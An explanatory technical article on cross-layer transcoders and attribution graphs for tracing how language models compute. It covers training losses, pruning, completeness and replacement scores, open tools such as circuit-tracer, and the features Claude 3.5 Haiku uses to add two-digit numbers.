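Each entry of *E*ᵢ*x*ᵢ measures how strongly the residual stream points in the direction of one feature's encoder vector. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above the feature's learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.6 stays 0.6. This filters out the weak signals that superposition produces without shrinking strong ones.

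The decoders then predict the output of each MLP. For layer *i*, the prediction is

*m̂*ᵢ = *D*₁ᵢ*f*₁ + *D*₂ᵢ*f*₂ + … + *D*ᵢᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where *D*ⱼᵢ is the matrix that carries features from layer *j* to the MLP output of layer *i*. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, adds up contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. A feature's activity depends only on the layer where it reads, but it has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. It can therefore write different things at different depths.

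Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, added up over the layers:

Σᵢ ‖*m̂*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ‖²

Because every layer counts, the CLT has to match the model's intermediate results as well as its final answer. The sparsity penalty is

λ Σᵢ Σₙ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢₙ‖ · *f*ᵢₙ).

Here *f*ᵢₙ is the activity of feature *n* at layer *i*, and ‖*d*ᵢₙ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, so their product measures how much the feature writes in total. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1 (tanh(0.1) is about 0.1, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is 0.99999). Doubling the output of a feature that already writes strongly therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the sum comes close to counting the active features. The simpler penalty in the 2024 transcoder keeps growing with activity,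 which makes useful features weaker than they should be.

Without the decoder length in the penalty, training could lower the penalty by halving a feature's activity and doubling its decoder vectors, which would leave the output unchanged. The researchers choose the constants λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy, and *c*, which sets how soon tanh levels off.

### Why the features cross layers, and what it costs

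In many transformers, including 18L, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a signal written early becomes weaker unless later layers write it again. Transcoders trained separately for each layer need a new feature for each of these repeated writes, while a CLT can represent all of them with one feature that writes to many layers.

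Ameisen and colleagues show the difference on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with Denmark. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced them all to features at layer 1. On a capital-analogy prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the answer was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break off if a feature is missing, but merging the steps may hide some that the model really takes.

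A CLT has a large number of decoder parameters. In a model with *L* MLPs, a feature at the first MLP has *L* decoder vectors and a feature at the last MLP has one, so the average is (*L* + 1)/2. The first layer of 18L has no MLP, so the model has 17 MLPs and the average is nine. A CLT for 18L therefore has nine times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For a model with 36 MLPs, the factor is 18.5.

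Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train CLTs for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For the 2B model, 2 million features and 1 billion tokens of text would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, at 50% efficiency. For the 9B model, 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 hours. Of this 18-fold increase, the additional features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the 9B model's longer vectors and additional layers account for the rest.

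A CLT needs fewer features than per-layer transcoders to reach the same quality. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained with the same amount of compute were better on some measures and about equal on others. They still expect per-layer transcoders, and even plain neurons, to give useful results for groups that find them easier to work with.

### How much of the model a CLT reproduces

The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million. In 18L, an average of 88 features were active per token, or about five per layer, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. In Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token and the error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues chose Haiku to illustrate addition because its features show clearer patterns, although its CLT has nearly twice the reconstruction error. Both errors are averages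 over varied text, so they don't measure either CLT's accuracy on sums.

Larger CLTs had lower error in both models. The number of active features stayed about the same in 18L as the CLTs grew. In Haiku it fell because Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty along with the size; otherwise it would have risen.

These errors were measured by giving the CLT the original model's activations at every layer. The replacement model is a harder test because it replaces every MLP output with the CLT's prediction, while attention runs as usual. An error at an early layer then changes the residual stream that later features read. Those features may receive inputs unlike any in their training, so errors can build up.

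With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, with books removed. They kept only the cases where 18L predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy tokens. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time on harder tokens isn't a substitute for it, so the researchers freeze attention and add the reconstruction errors back when they study a single prompt.

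Replacement models built from CLTs matched 18L's output more often than those built from per-layer transcoders. CLTs also had lower reconstruction error, and their features scored better on automated measures of interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than a baseline that kept only the model's most active neurons.

The accuracy advantage may not carry over to other networks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) made the same comparison on ViT-B/32, an image classifier. CLTs matched or slightly outperformed per-layer transcoders when they replaced MLP outputs only at the token the classifier uses for its answer, and the two were comparable when they replaced outputs at all tokens. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer at every token. The paper still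 favors CLTs because they show directly what each layer contributes to later ones, which seems a stronger argument for them than accuracy.

### Cheaper training and a shared budget

Anthropic did not release its training code, so *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders. Its architecture is essentially the same as Anthropic's, and the gains come from engineering. The library splits the features among several GPUs and, once few enough are active, looks up only the active features' decoder vectors. It can also compress the language model's activations and store them on disk. Compression reduced storage for one training run from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but rounding the stored numbers to eight bits introduced a 12.5% error.

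That run trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, on 300 million tokens. It took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Anthropic's CLT for Haiku, a much larger model, explained roughly the same share. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, which is the share of influence on an answer in an attribution graph that comes from the prompt through features rather than from reconstruction errors. The results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to training on reconstruction error as a stand-in.

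A later variant changes how active features are chosen. With JumpReLU, researchers can't predict how many features a given penalty will leave active, so reaching a target number can take several compute-intensive runs. TopK sets the number exactly, but using the same number in every layer is wasteful because middle layers are harder to reconstruct. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the features of all layers together by activation times decoder length and keep the highest-ranked for each token. They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 features per layer and a limit of 360 active features.

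| Method | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| TopK, one budget for all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

A feature is dead if it did not fire on about the last 8.2 million tokens of training. With a shared budget, most middle layers received 12 to 14 active features, while the last layer received fewer than one on average.

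The shared budget improved reconstruction only slightly over ten features per layer. With ten per layer, more than 40% of the variance in each of layers 15 to 19 was unexplained, and the shared budget lowered this by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Reconstruction got slightly worse in the last nine layers. The rise in the replacement score, from 0.577 to 0.617, matters more for tracing circuits.

The larger gap between TopK and JumpReLU is weak evidence against Anthropic's method, because Zhuo and colleagues trained their JumpReLU version with a sparsity penalty based on a target number of active features instead of Anthropic's tanh penalty. The trained model missed that target, and 41.2% of its features were dead, which suggests that training went badly.

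Fixing the number of active features also makes it simpler to use only their decoder vectors during training. On 128 GPUs, the time for a training step fell from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9x speedup. Dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently gave a 1.9x speedup by itself.

Larger CLTs alone are unlikely to remove the reconstruction error. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11% in relative terms. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

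Another approach changes what the features have to predict. A squared-error loss penalizes errors in everything an MLP writes, whether or not later layers use it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead trains transcoders backwards from the output. The last layer's transcoder learns to predict the model's logits, and each earlier one learns to predict the sparse features of the layer after it.

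## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer back to the prompt

The replacement model often disagrees with the original model, so tracing the replacement's computation could explain an answer the original never gave. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. This model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and an attribution graph maps how it computes that output.

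### Building the local replacement model

The researchers first choose a prompt, such as `calc: 36+59=`, and run the original model on it once. They record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators (the numbers each layer divides the residual stream by) and the output of every MLP.

Next, they freeze attention and normalisation. Every head uses its recorded pattern and every layer its recorded denominator, whatever the residual stream contains. Finally, they add the CLT's errors back. At each layer *i* and token position, the error is

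*ε*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *m̂*ᵢ,

the real MLP output minus the CLT's prediction, and it enters the local replacement model as a fixed vector. The prediction plus the error equals the real output, so every activation and every logit matches the original.

This match doesn't show that the CLT is accurate. A CLT that always predicted zero would match too, because the errors would then contain the MLPs' entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Researchers can separately measure how closely the local replacement model and the original model agree after a change.

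With these values frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. An attention head with a fixed pattern is linear, as is division by a fixed number, and the features have replaced the MLPs. A feature's pre-activation, its value before JumpReLU, is therefore an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

The sum is exact for the pre-activation but not for the activity, which drops to zero below the threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image diffusion models, points out that the pre-activation stays informative even when the feature is inactive. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so a researcher who suspects that the prompt suppressed a feature has to add it to the graph.

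### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the prompt's tokens, and feature nodes stand for active features at particular token positions. Error nodes stand for what the CLT failed to reconstruct at a given layer and position. Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. Edges run forward from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. No edges lead into an error node, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

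The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

edge(*s* → *t*) = *f*ₛ × Σᵢ *e*ₜ · (*J*ᵢ *d*ₛᵢ).

Here *f*ₛ is the activity of the source, *d*ₛᵢ is its decoder vector for layer *i*, and *e*ₜ is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the layer where *s* reads to the last layer before *t* reads. *J*ᵢ is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that converts a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer *i* into a change where the target reads.

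The Jacobian adds up every route from where the source writes to where the target reads. At each layer, a vector can stay in the residual stream or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and the head's matrices. If the source and target are at the same position, the route that stays in the residual stream gives the virtual weight. The routes through attention change with the attention pattern. For an edge from a token or error node, the token's embedding or the error vector replaces the source's activation times its decoder vector. With per-layer transcoders, the sum over the layers the source writes to has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version for Gemma 3 4B.

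One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges when the frozen parts and the MLP outputs are treated as constants. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) contrast this with earlier work that switched features off one at a time, which took a forward pass for each, and with faster gradient methods that only estimated the effects. The core of the method comes from Dunefsky and colleagues. In their graphs, a node's incoming edges add up to its full value only if the transcoders make no errors, but adding error nodes removes that condition.

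### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a lookup-table feature for "6+9" at the = position has a threshold of 2. On 36+59, an "ends in 6" feature at the token 36 has an activity of 3. An attention head at = gives that token a weight of 0.5, and the decoder, the head's matrices and the encoder together contribute a factor of 0.8. The edge from this feature to the lookup-table feature is therefore 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. An "ends in 9" feature at the token 59 contributes 1.0, and an error node contributes 0.3.

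The total of 2.5 is above the threshold, so the feature fires at that value. Without the 9 the total would be 1.5, and without the 6 it would be 1.3, so in either case the feature would stay at zero. The contributions add, but the threshold makes the feature respond only when both digits are present. Computing a last digit requires this joint response to both operands.

The three inputs contribute 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 of the total. These shares don't predict the effect of removing an input. Removing "ends in 6" would turn the feature off completely, rather than reduce its activity by 48%, while removing the error would only lower its activity to 2.2.

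### Influence and pruning

Many nodes affect the answer only through other nodes. To measure these indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues put the edges in a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. They take absolute values and divide each row by its total, so the row for "6+9" contains 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. Because of the absolute values, an input that suppresses a feature counts as much as an equally strong input that promotes it.

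The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Suppose the output node for 95 gets 0.6 of its input from "6+9", 0.1 directly from each of the two digit features, and 0.2 from a second error node. "Ends in 6" then has an influence of 0.1 through its direct edge and 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 through "6+9", or 0.388 altogether. The matrix *A* contains the one-step paths, *A*² the two-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

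*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The right-hand side is the matrix version of the formula for a geometric series. If the graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

They use these influences to prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues set both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

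Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The trade-off looks like this for one graph, made from an acronym prompt:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
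| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose the digit features in the invented example get all their input from their tokens. Then 0.388 of the influence comes from 36 and 0.34 from 59, so the replacement score is 0.73. The two error nodes account for the other 0.27.

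The completeness score measures each step separately. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The shares are 0.80 for the answer, 0.88 for "6+9" and 1 for each digit feature. If the answer has a weight of 1, the weighted average is 0.88.

Errors compound along a path in the replacement score, while the completeness score gives partial credit at each step. If 10% of the input at every step came from errors, completeness would be 0.9 for a path of any length, but only 0.59 of the influence would still lead back to the prompt after five steps. Shorter paths therefore help the replacement score in particular, which probably explains much of the difference between two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which should continue with "telephone". The CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness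 and 0.61 for replacement, while the graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

Those scores and the average path lengths for the capital-analogy prompt each describe one prompt. The average path length is the average number of steps from a token to the answer, with each path weighted by its strength. It is about 2.7 steps in the invented example. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged both scores over 260 prompts for 18L. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, and adding features gave diminishing gains.

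In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. The researchers also tested the expectation that skip transcoders would be better for circuits. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately but generally had lower replacement scores, perhaps because the skip path carries errors forward from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, they had a net advantage over plain per-layer transcoders, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

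A replacement model can match the original's output more closely without giving better graphs. The laboratories gave one set of GPT-2 transcoders further training to match the original model's output probabilities. The KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Nodes removed by pruning count as errors in the graph's two scores, so heavy pruning lowers both. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

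Error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal features got their input. The review also reports that error nodes often obscure the important circuits.

### Supernodes

Even a well-pruned graph contains many features that do nearly the same job. Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with DAG. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode.

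They had no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on the claim they wanted to examine, they grouped features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They included some polysemantic features, such as one in a "Michael Jordan" supernode that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

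Diagrams in papers usually show these supernodes instead of the pruned graph. No score measures how much of the behaviour such a diagram explains. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to compute one because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as "this is a math problem" features in addition prompts. They left readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

The work is also slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Their alternative tests each feature on four or five related prompts, records the words it fires on, and uses fixed rules to assign it a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

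In a Gemma 2 2B graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, this method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Counting only these features, the completeness score was 0.83 and the replacement score was 0.53. A human annotator had grouped 21 features into five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic groups' higher scores are expected because they contained over 20 times as many features.

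Birardi and Paulo also used the groups to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin. The automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38, though the human annotations covered only the Dallas side of each swap. Random features never worked, and the features with the most influence in the graph worked for six states, so influence alone is evidently a poor guide to which features carry a particular concept. These success rates are closer to a best case than an average, because the researchers searched for a suitable intervention strength and counted a swap as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked.

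### Testing a graph with constrained patching

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model. This is awkward with a CLT because each feature writes to many layers. If a researcher adds the change at layers 2 and 3 as the model runs, the change at layer 2 may already carry through to layer 3, so its effect there is counted twice.

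Constrained patching prevents this. The researchers choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5, and take the MLP outputs recorded there on the normal run. They adjust each output by the change in the feature's contribution, hold it at the new value, and let the MLPs after that range run as usual. Attention patterns remain frozen.

The MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change, so the choice of end layer matters. In the DAG graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond. A range that covers those layers blocks the effects the researchers want to see. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues used the end layer that suppressed the answer most, so their results are close to a best case. They also describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recomputes the features within the range. It captures more of the knock-on effects, but errors can build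 up.

Researchers often push features to negative values because setting them to zero has too little effect. This is probably because a supernode contains only part of the signal it represents. If half of the signal for "ends in 6" is in the supernode and the rest is in error nodes and ungrouped features, setting the supernode to zero removes only half of the signal. Multiplying it by −1 cancels the other half too. The range of patched layers may also miss some of what the features write.

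The intervention strength needed to change the answer varies a lot. In the DAG graph, one supernode contains a single feature for saying a word whose second letter is A. Intervening on it at a strength of −1 had little effect on the answer, but −5 had a visible effect. Hanna and colleagues multiplied Gemma 2 2B's Texas features by −4 and set its California features to ten times their usual activity. The probability of Austin fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and Sacramento became the top answer at 30.3%. Changes this large can show that a feature pushes in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence of how much it normally contributes.

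Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is also automatic. With attention frozen, an edge measures how much the source feature's decoder vectors contribute, through fixed weights, to the target feature's input along its encoder vector. The experiment changes the contribution of those same vectors through the same weights, so agreement is guaranteed if the patched range extends to the layer where the target reads. In the invented example, suppressing "ends in 6" has to lower the input to "6+9". The experiment does test whether the drop in "6+9" then lowers the score of 95.

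Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, separated these later effects from the direct ones. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 14B continues with "an", and the graph contains features for "accountant" that feed "say a/an" features. Across a set of such prompts, switching off the planned-word features made the right article less likely when that article was "an". The probability fell less when they froze all other features so that only direct effects remained. Amplifying the planned-word features had raised the probability of "an" on prompts where the model had failed, but with the other features frozen, it lowered that probability as often as it raised it. The intermediate features therefore seem to contribute to the choice of article, as the graph indicates.

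Birardi and Paulo did not freeze attention in their swaps, so their successes are stronger evidence than those obtained with attention frozen. But even a well-tested graph covers only one prompt. The joint review calls such graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computes 57+39 but not directly how it adds in general.

### Public tools

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a public version of the method two months after the original papers. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, built circuit-tracer, a code library that makes and prunes attribution graphs and runs interventions. It doesn't train transcoders, so users need an existing set for their model. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. Other groups have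 written their own versions, and Draye and colleagues' CLT-Forge library also supports attribution graphs.

Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, offers the same functions without programming. Users can type in a prompt, click through the graph, group nodes into supernodes and see the texts that activate each feature. Hanna and colleagues list Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B as the models the site can trace on demand. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna added graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that also have nodes for attention (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

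The library began with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and now covers larger models. The page for PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, which describes version 0.5.0 from a separately maintained copy of the code, lists these transcoders:

| Model | Size | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
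| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can explore the addition graphs that Anthropic published but can't trace new sums in the model.

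## The features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two-digit numbers

An attribution graph shows which features were active on 36+59, but a feature active on one sum could be responding to the 59, to any number ending in 9, or to any sum ending in 5. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on `calc: a+b=` for every *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. They displayed each feature's activity at the = position as an operand plot, a 100 by 100 grid with one cell per sum. They took the format from Nikankin and colleagues, who had used it for single neurons.

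### How to read an operand plot

The grid shows a feature's activity with the first operand along the bottom and the second up the side. A feature that responds only to the second operand is active along whole rows, so its plot shows horizontal stripes. For example, a feature for exactly 59 gives one stripe, and a feature for numbers ending in 9 gives ten evenly spaced stripes. Features for the first operand give vertical stripes, and a feature that responds to a number in either place gives both kinds.

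Sums with the same answer, such as 36+59, 37+58 and 38+57, lie on a diagonal that slopes down to the right. A feature for "the sum is 95" would show a single diagonal line. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" shows 20 parallel lines, one for each of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195.

A grid of separate points means that the feature fires only when each operand ends in a particular digit. If those digits are 6 for the first operand and 9 for the second, the feature fires only at the 100 points where ten vertical stripes would cross ten horizontal ones.

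Features for approximate size produce blurred shapes. A feature for an operand near 57 produces a thick stripe that fades at the edges, and one for a sum near 92 produces a wide diagonal band. A feature that activates only when one operand is near 36 and the other is near 60 produces a blurred patch.

The plot shows which of these 10,000 prompts a feature fires on, but not what the feature does when it fires. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also looked at how strongly each feature directly promotes or suppresses each number as the answer.

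### Kinds of feature

Ameisen and colleagues sorted the features by hand according to their step in the calculation and their precision. At the operands' tokens, they found features for the exact number, its last digit and its rough size. At the = position, "add" features carry similar information about one operand, lookup-table features respond to a combination of both operands, and sum features respond to a property of the result.

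The table lists some of the features active at = on 36+59, with the patterns that their labels imply.

| Feature | Role | Precision | Pattern in the operand plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add something near 57 | One operand | Approximate | Blurred stripe |
| Add something ending in 9 | One operand | Last digit | Ten sharp stripes |
| Near 36 plus near 60 | Lookup table | Approximate | Blurred patch |
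| Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Lookup table | Last digit | Grid of points |
| Sum near 92 | Sum | Approximate | Blurred diagonal band |
| Sum ends in 5 | Sum | Last digit | 20 sharp diagonals |
| Sum ends in 95 | Sum | Last two digits | Long diagonal at 95, short one at 195 |

The approximate features don't have to be centred on the numbers in the problem. For example, the "near 57" feature is active for 59, and the "near 92" feature is active for 95. The approximate features also cover ranges of different widths, so precision is more of a scale than a set of three categories.

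Some features close to the output are easier to describe by the answers they promote. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the effect of three of these on every number from 0 to 999. One promotes numbers that start with 9. Another promotes numbers that start with 95 and, less strongly, numbers that end with 95. Since 95 is the only sum of two numbers below 100 that starts with 95, this feature nearly identifies the answer. The third promotes what the researchers call simple numbers, which are small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Almost no feature represents the whole answer before the very last layers.

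These categories describe how the CLT divides up the computation, and there may be other ways to divide it. Ameisen and colleagues say that some of the less important features, whose roughly periodic plots are hard to interpret, may be artefacts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report similar evidence from Llama 3.1 8B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Most of the important addition features they examined closely match single neurons, but a weaker group matches less well, and they consider that group a by-product of transcoder training.

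### Why the calculation needs an intermediate step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a "sum ends in 5" feature can't be computed directly from the two last digits in one step, so the model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table features provide. The reason is what they call the parallelogram constraint. It follows from the same argument that rules out exact last digits in a network without MLPs, applied to a single feature.

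Suppose attention has copied information about both operands to the = position, and a feature reads it there. The feature's input is then an affine function of the two operands, meaning one contribution from *a*, plus one from *b*, plus a constant:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) + *k*

Each of the contributions *u* and *v* can be any function of its own operand. The feature fires when *p* is above its threshold.

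A feature for "the sum is 5" has to fire for both 1+4 and 2+3. However,

*p*(1, 4) + *p*(2, 3) = *p*(1, 3) + *p*(2, 4),

because each side adds up *u*(1), *u*(2), *v*(3), *v*(4) and twice *k*. Say the threshold is 2 and the feature's input is 2.5 for both 1+4 and 2+3. That makes 5 in total, so the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 must also add up to 5, and at least one of them must be 2.5 or more. The feature therefore also fires for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6, and the same argument works for any threshold.

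A lookup-table feature doesn't have this problem. The 6+9 feature fires for 36+59 and 46+29. Swapping their second operands gives 36+29 and 46+59, which also combine a 6 with a 9, so the feature correctly fires for them too. But a feature built in one step can cover only one such pair of digits without mistakes. Ten pairs give a last digit of 5, from 0+5 and 1+4 to 9+6, and swapping the second digits of any two gives two wrong last digits. If each lookup-table feature fires for only one pair, the model needs ten of them for each last digit, or 100 in all. A "sum ends in 5" feature can then fire whenever any of the ten features for that digit is active.

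The constraint also applies to approximate sums. One step can compute "the sum is at least 88", using *u*(*a*) = *a* and *v*(*b*) = *b*, but not "the sum is near 92", which also has an upper limit. Both 40+52 and 60+32 make 92, and exchanging their second operands gives 40+32 = 72 and 60+52 = 112. A feature that fired for the first two sums would have to fire for at least one of the other two. The "near 36 plus near 60" feature avoids this problem because it covers only a small range of operands, within which exchanging them changes the sum by just a few units.

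So the model needs an intermediate step, but the constraint doesn't require a lookup table. For approximate sums, a later feature could combine "at least 88" with "not at least 97". Small networks trained on modular addition use waves for their intermediate step. Training a CLT for sparsity may favour lookup tables, since a feature for one pair of digits is active on only 1% of the sums.

### What the derivation assumes

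The argument fails if one operand's contribution depends on the other operand. Attention could cause this. An attribution graph freezes attention for a single prompt, but the argument compares four prompts, and the model may weight the operands differently in each. Normalisation could also differ between the prompts.

An earlier layer might already have combined the operands. This could happen at the second operand's token, because attention lets that position read the first operand, or at the = position, where a feature in a later layer can read the output of earlier lookup-table features.

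The simple picture may not fully explain the 6+9 feature, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 in either order. Under the constraint, a feature that fires for both 6+9 and 9+6 must also fire for 6+6 or 9+9. Either this feature does, which would make its label slightly wrong, or one of the assumptions doesn't hold for it.

The derivation also assumes that a unit adds up its inputs before it applies a nonlinear function. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this is true of both the CLT's features and the neurons of the models they studied. It isn't true of the gated MLPs in many open models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. A gated neuron computes two linear projections of the residual stream and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski explain that at high activity,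 the result is roughly the product of the two projections.

The constraint doesn't apply to a product of two linear readings. If the readings are *a*+*b*−4 and 6−*a*−*b*, their product is 1 when the sum is 5, 0 when it is 4 or 6, and negative for every other whole-number sum. One gated neuron could detect a sum of 5 this way. A transcoder trained on the same layer would need several features to reproduce that, because each of its features has only one linear reading. In a model with gated MLPs, lookup-table features could therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

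### The same sums in a smaller model

Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in 18L, but its features are less precise. 18L is also slightly less accurate, getting 98.6% of these sums right compared with 100% for Haiku. They suggest that the imprecise features may explain the errors.

The comparison doesn't show whether the differences come from the models or from their transcoders. 18L's largest CLT had a third as many features as Haiku's, so it might have missed distinctions that 18L makes. But that CLT also had a lower reconstruction error than Haiku's on general text, which is some evidence against this explanation.

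For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues also published an interactive map of 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition. They kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. This threshold would include a feature for the exact sum 95, which is the answer to 96 of the prompts, but exclude one active only on 36+59 and 59+36. The map therefore can't show whether 18L memorised some individual addition problems.

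### Mistakes in labelling the features

Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts on which it fires. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for the addition features, they made numerous mistakes, even though addition is an unusually easy case. For example, they mistook a 6+9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what came after the places where it fired.

The 6+9 feature is easy to mistake for a "sum ends in 5" feature because, when an addition makes it fire, the next number should end in 5. A sum such as 7+8 would distinguish them, since only the "sum ends in 5" feature would fire, but texts chosen because the 6+9 feature fires on them leave out such sums. The two are easy to tell apart on operand plots, where "sum ends in 5" covers 1,000 cells in diagonal lines and 6+9 covers 100 separate points, or 200 if it responds to both orders.

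The researchers also struggled to tell apart approximate features of different widths. Another difficulty was that some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset. If most of the sums in the texts involved prices like 9.99, for instance, a feature for any number ending in 9 could look like a feature for 99.

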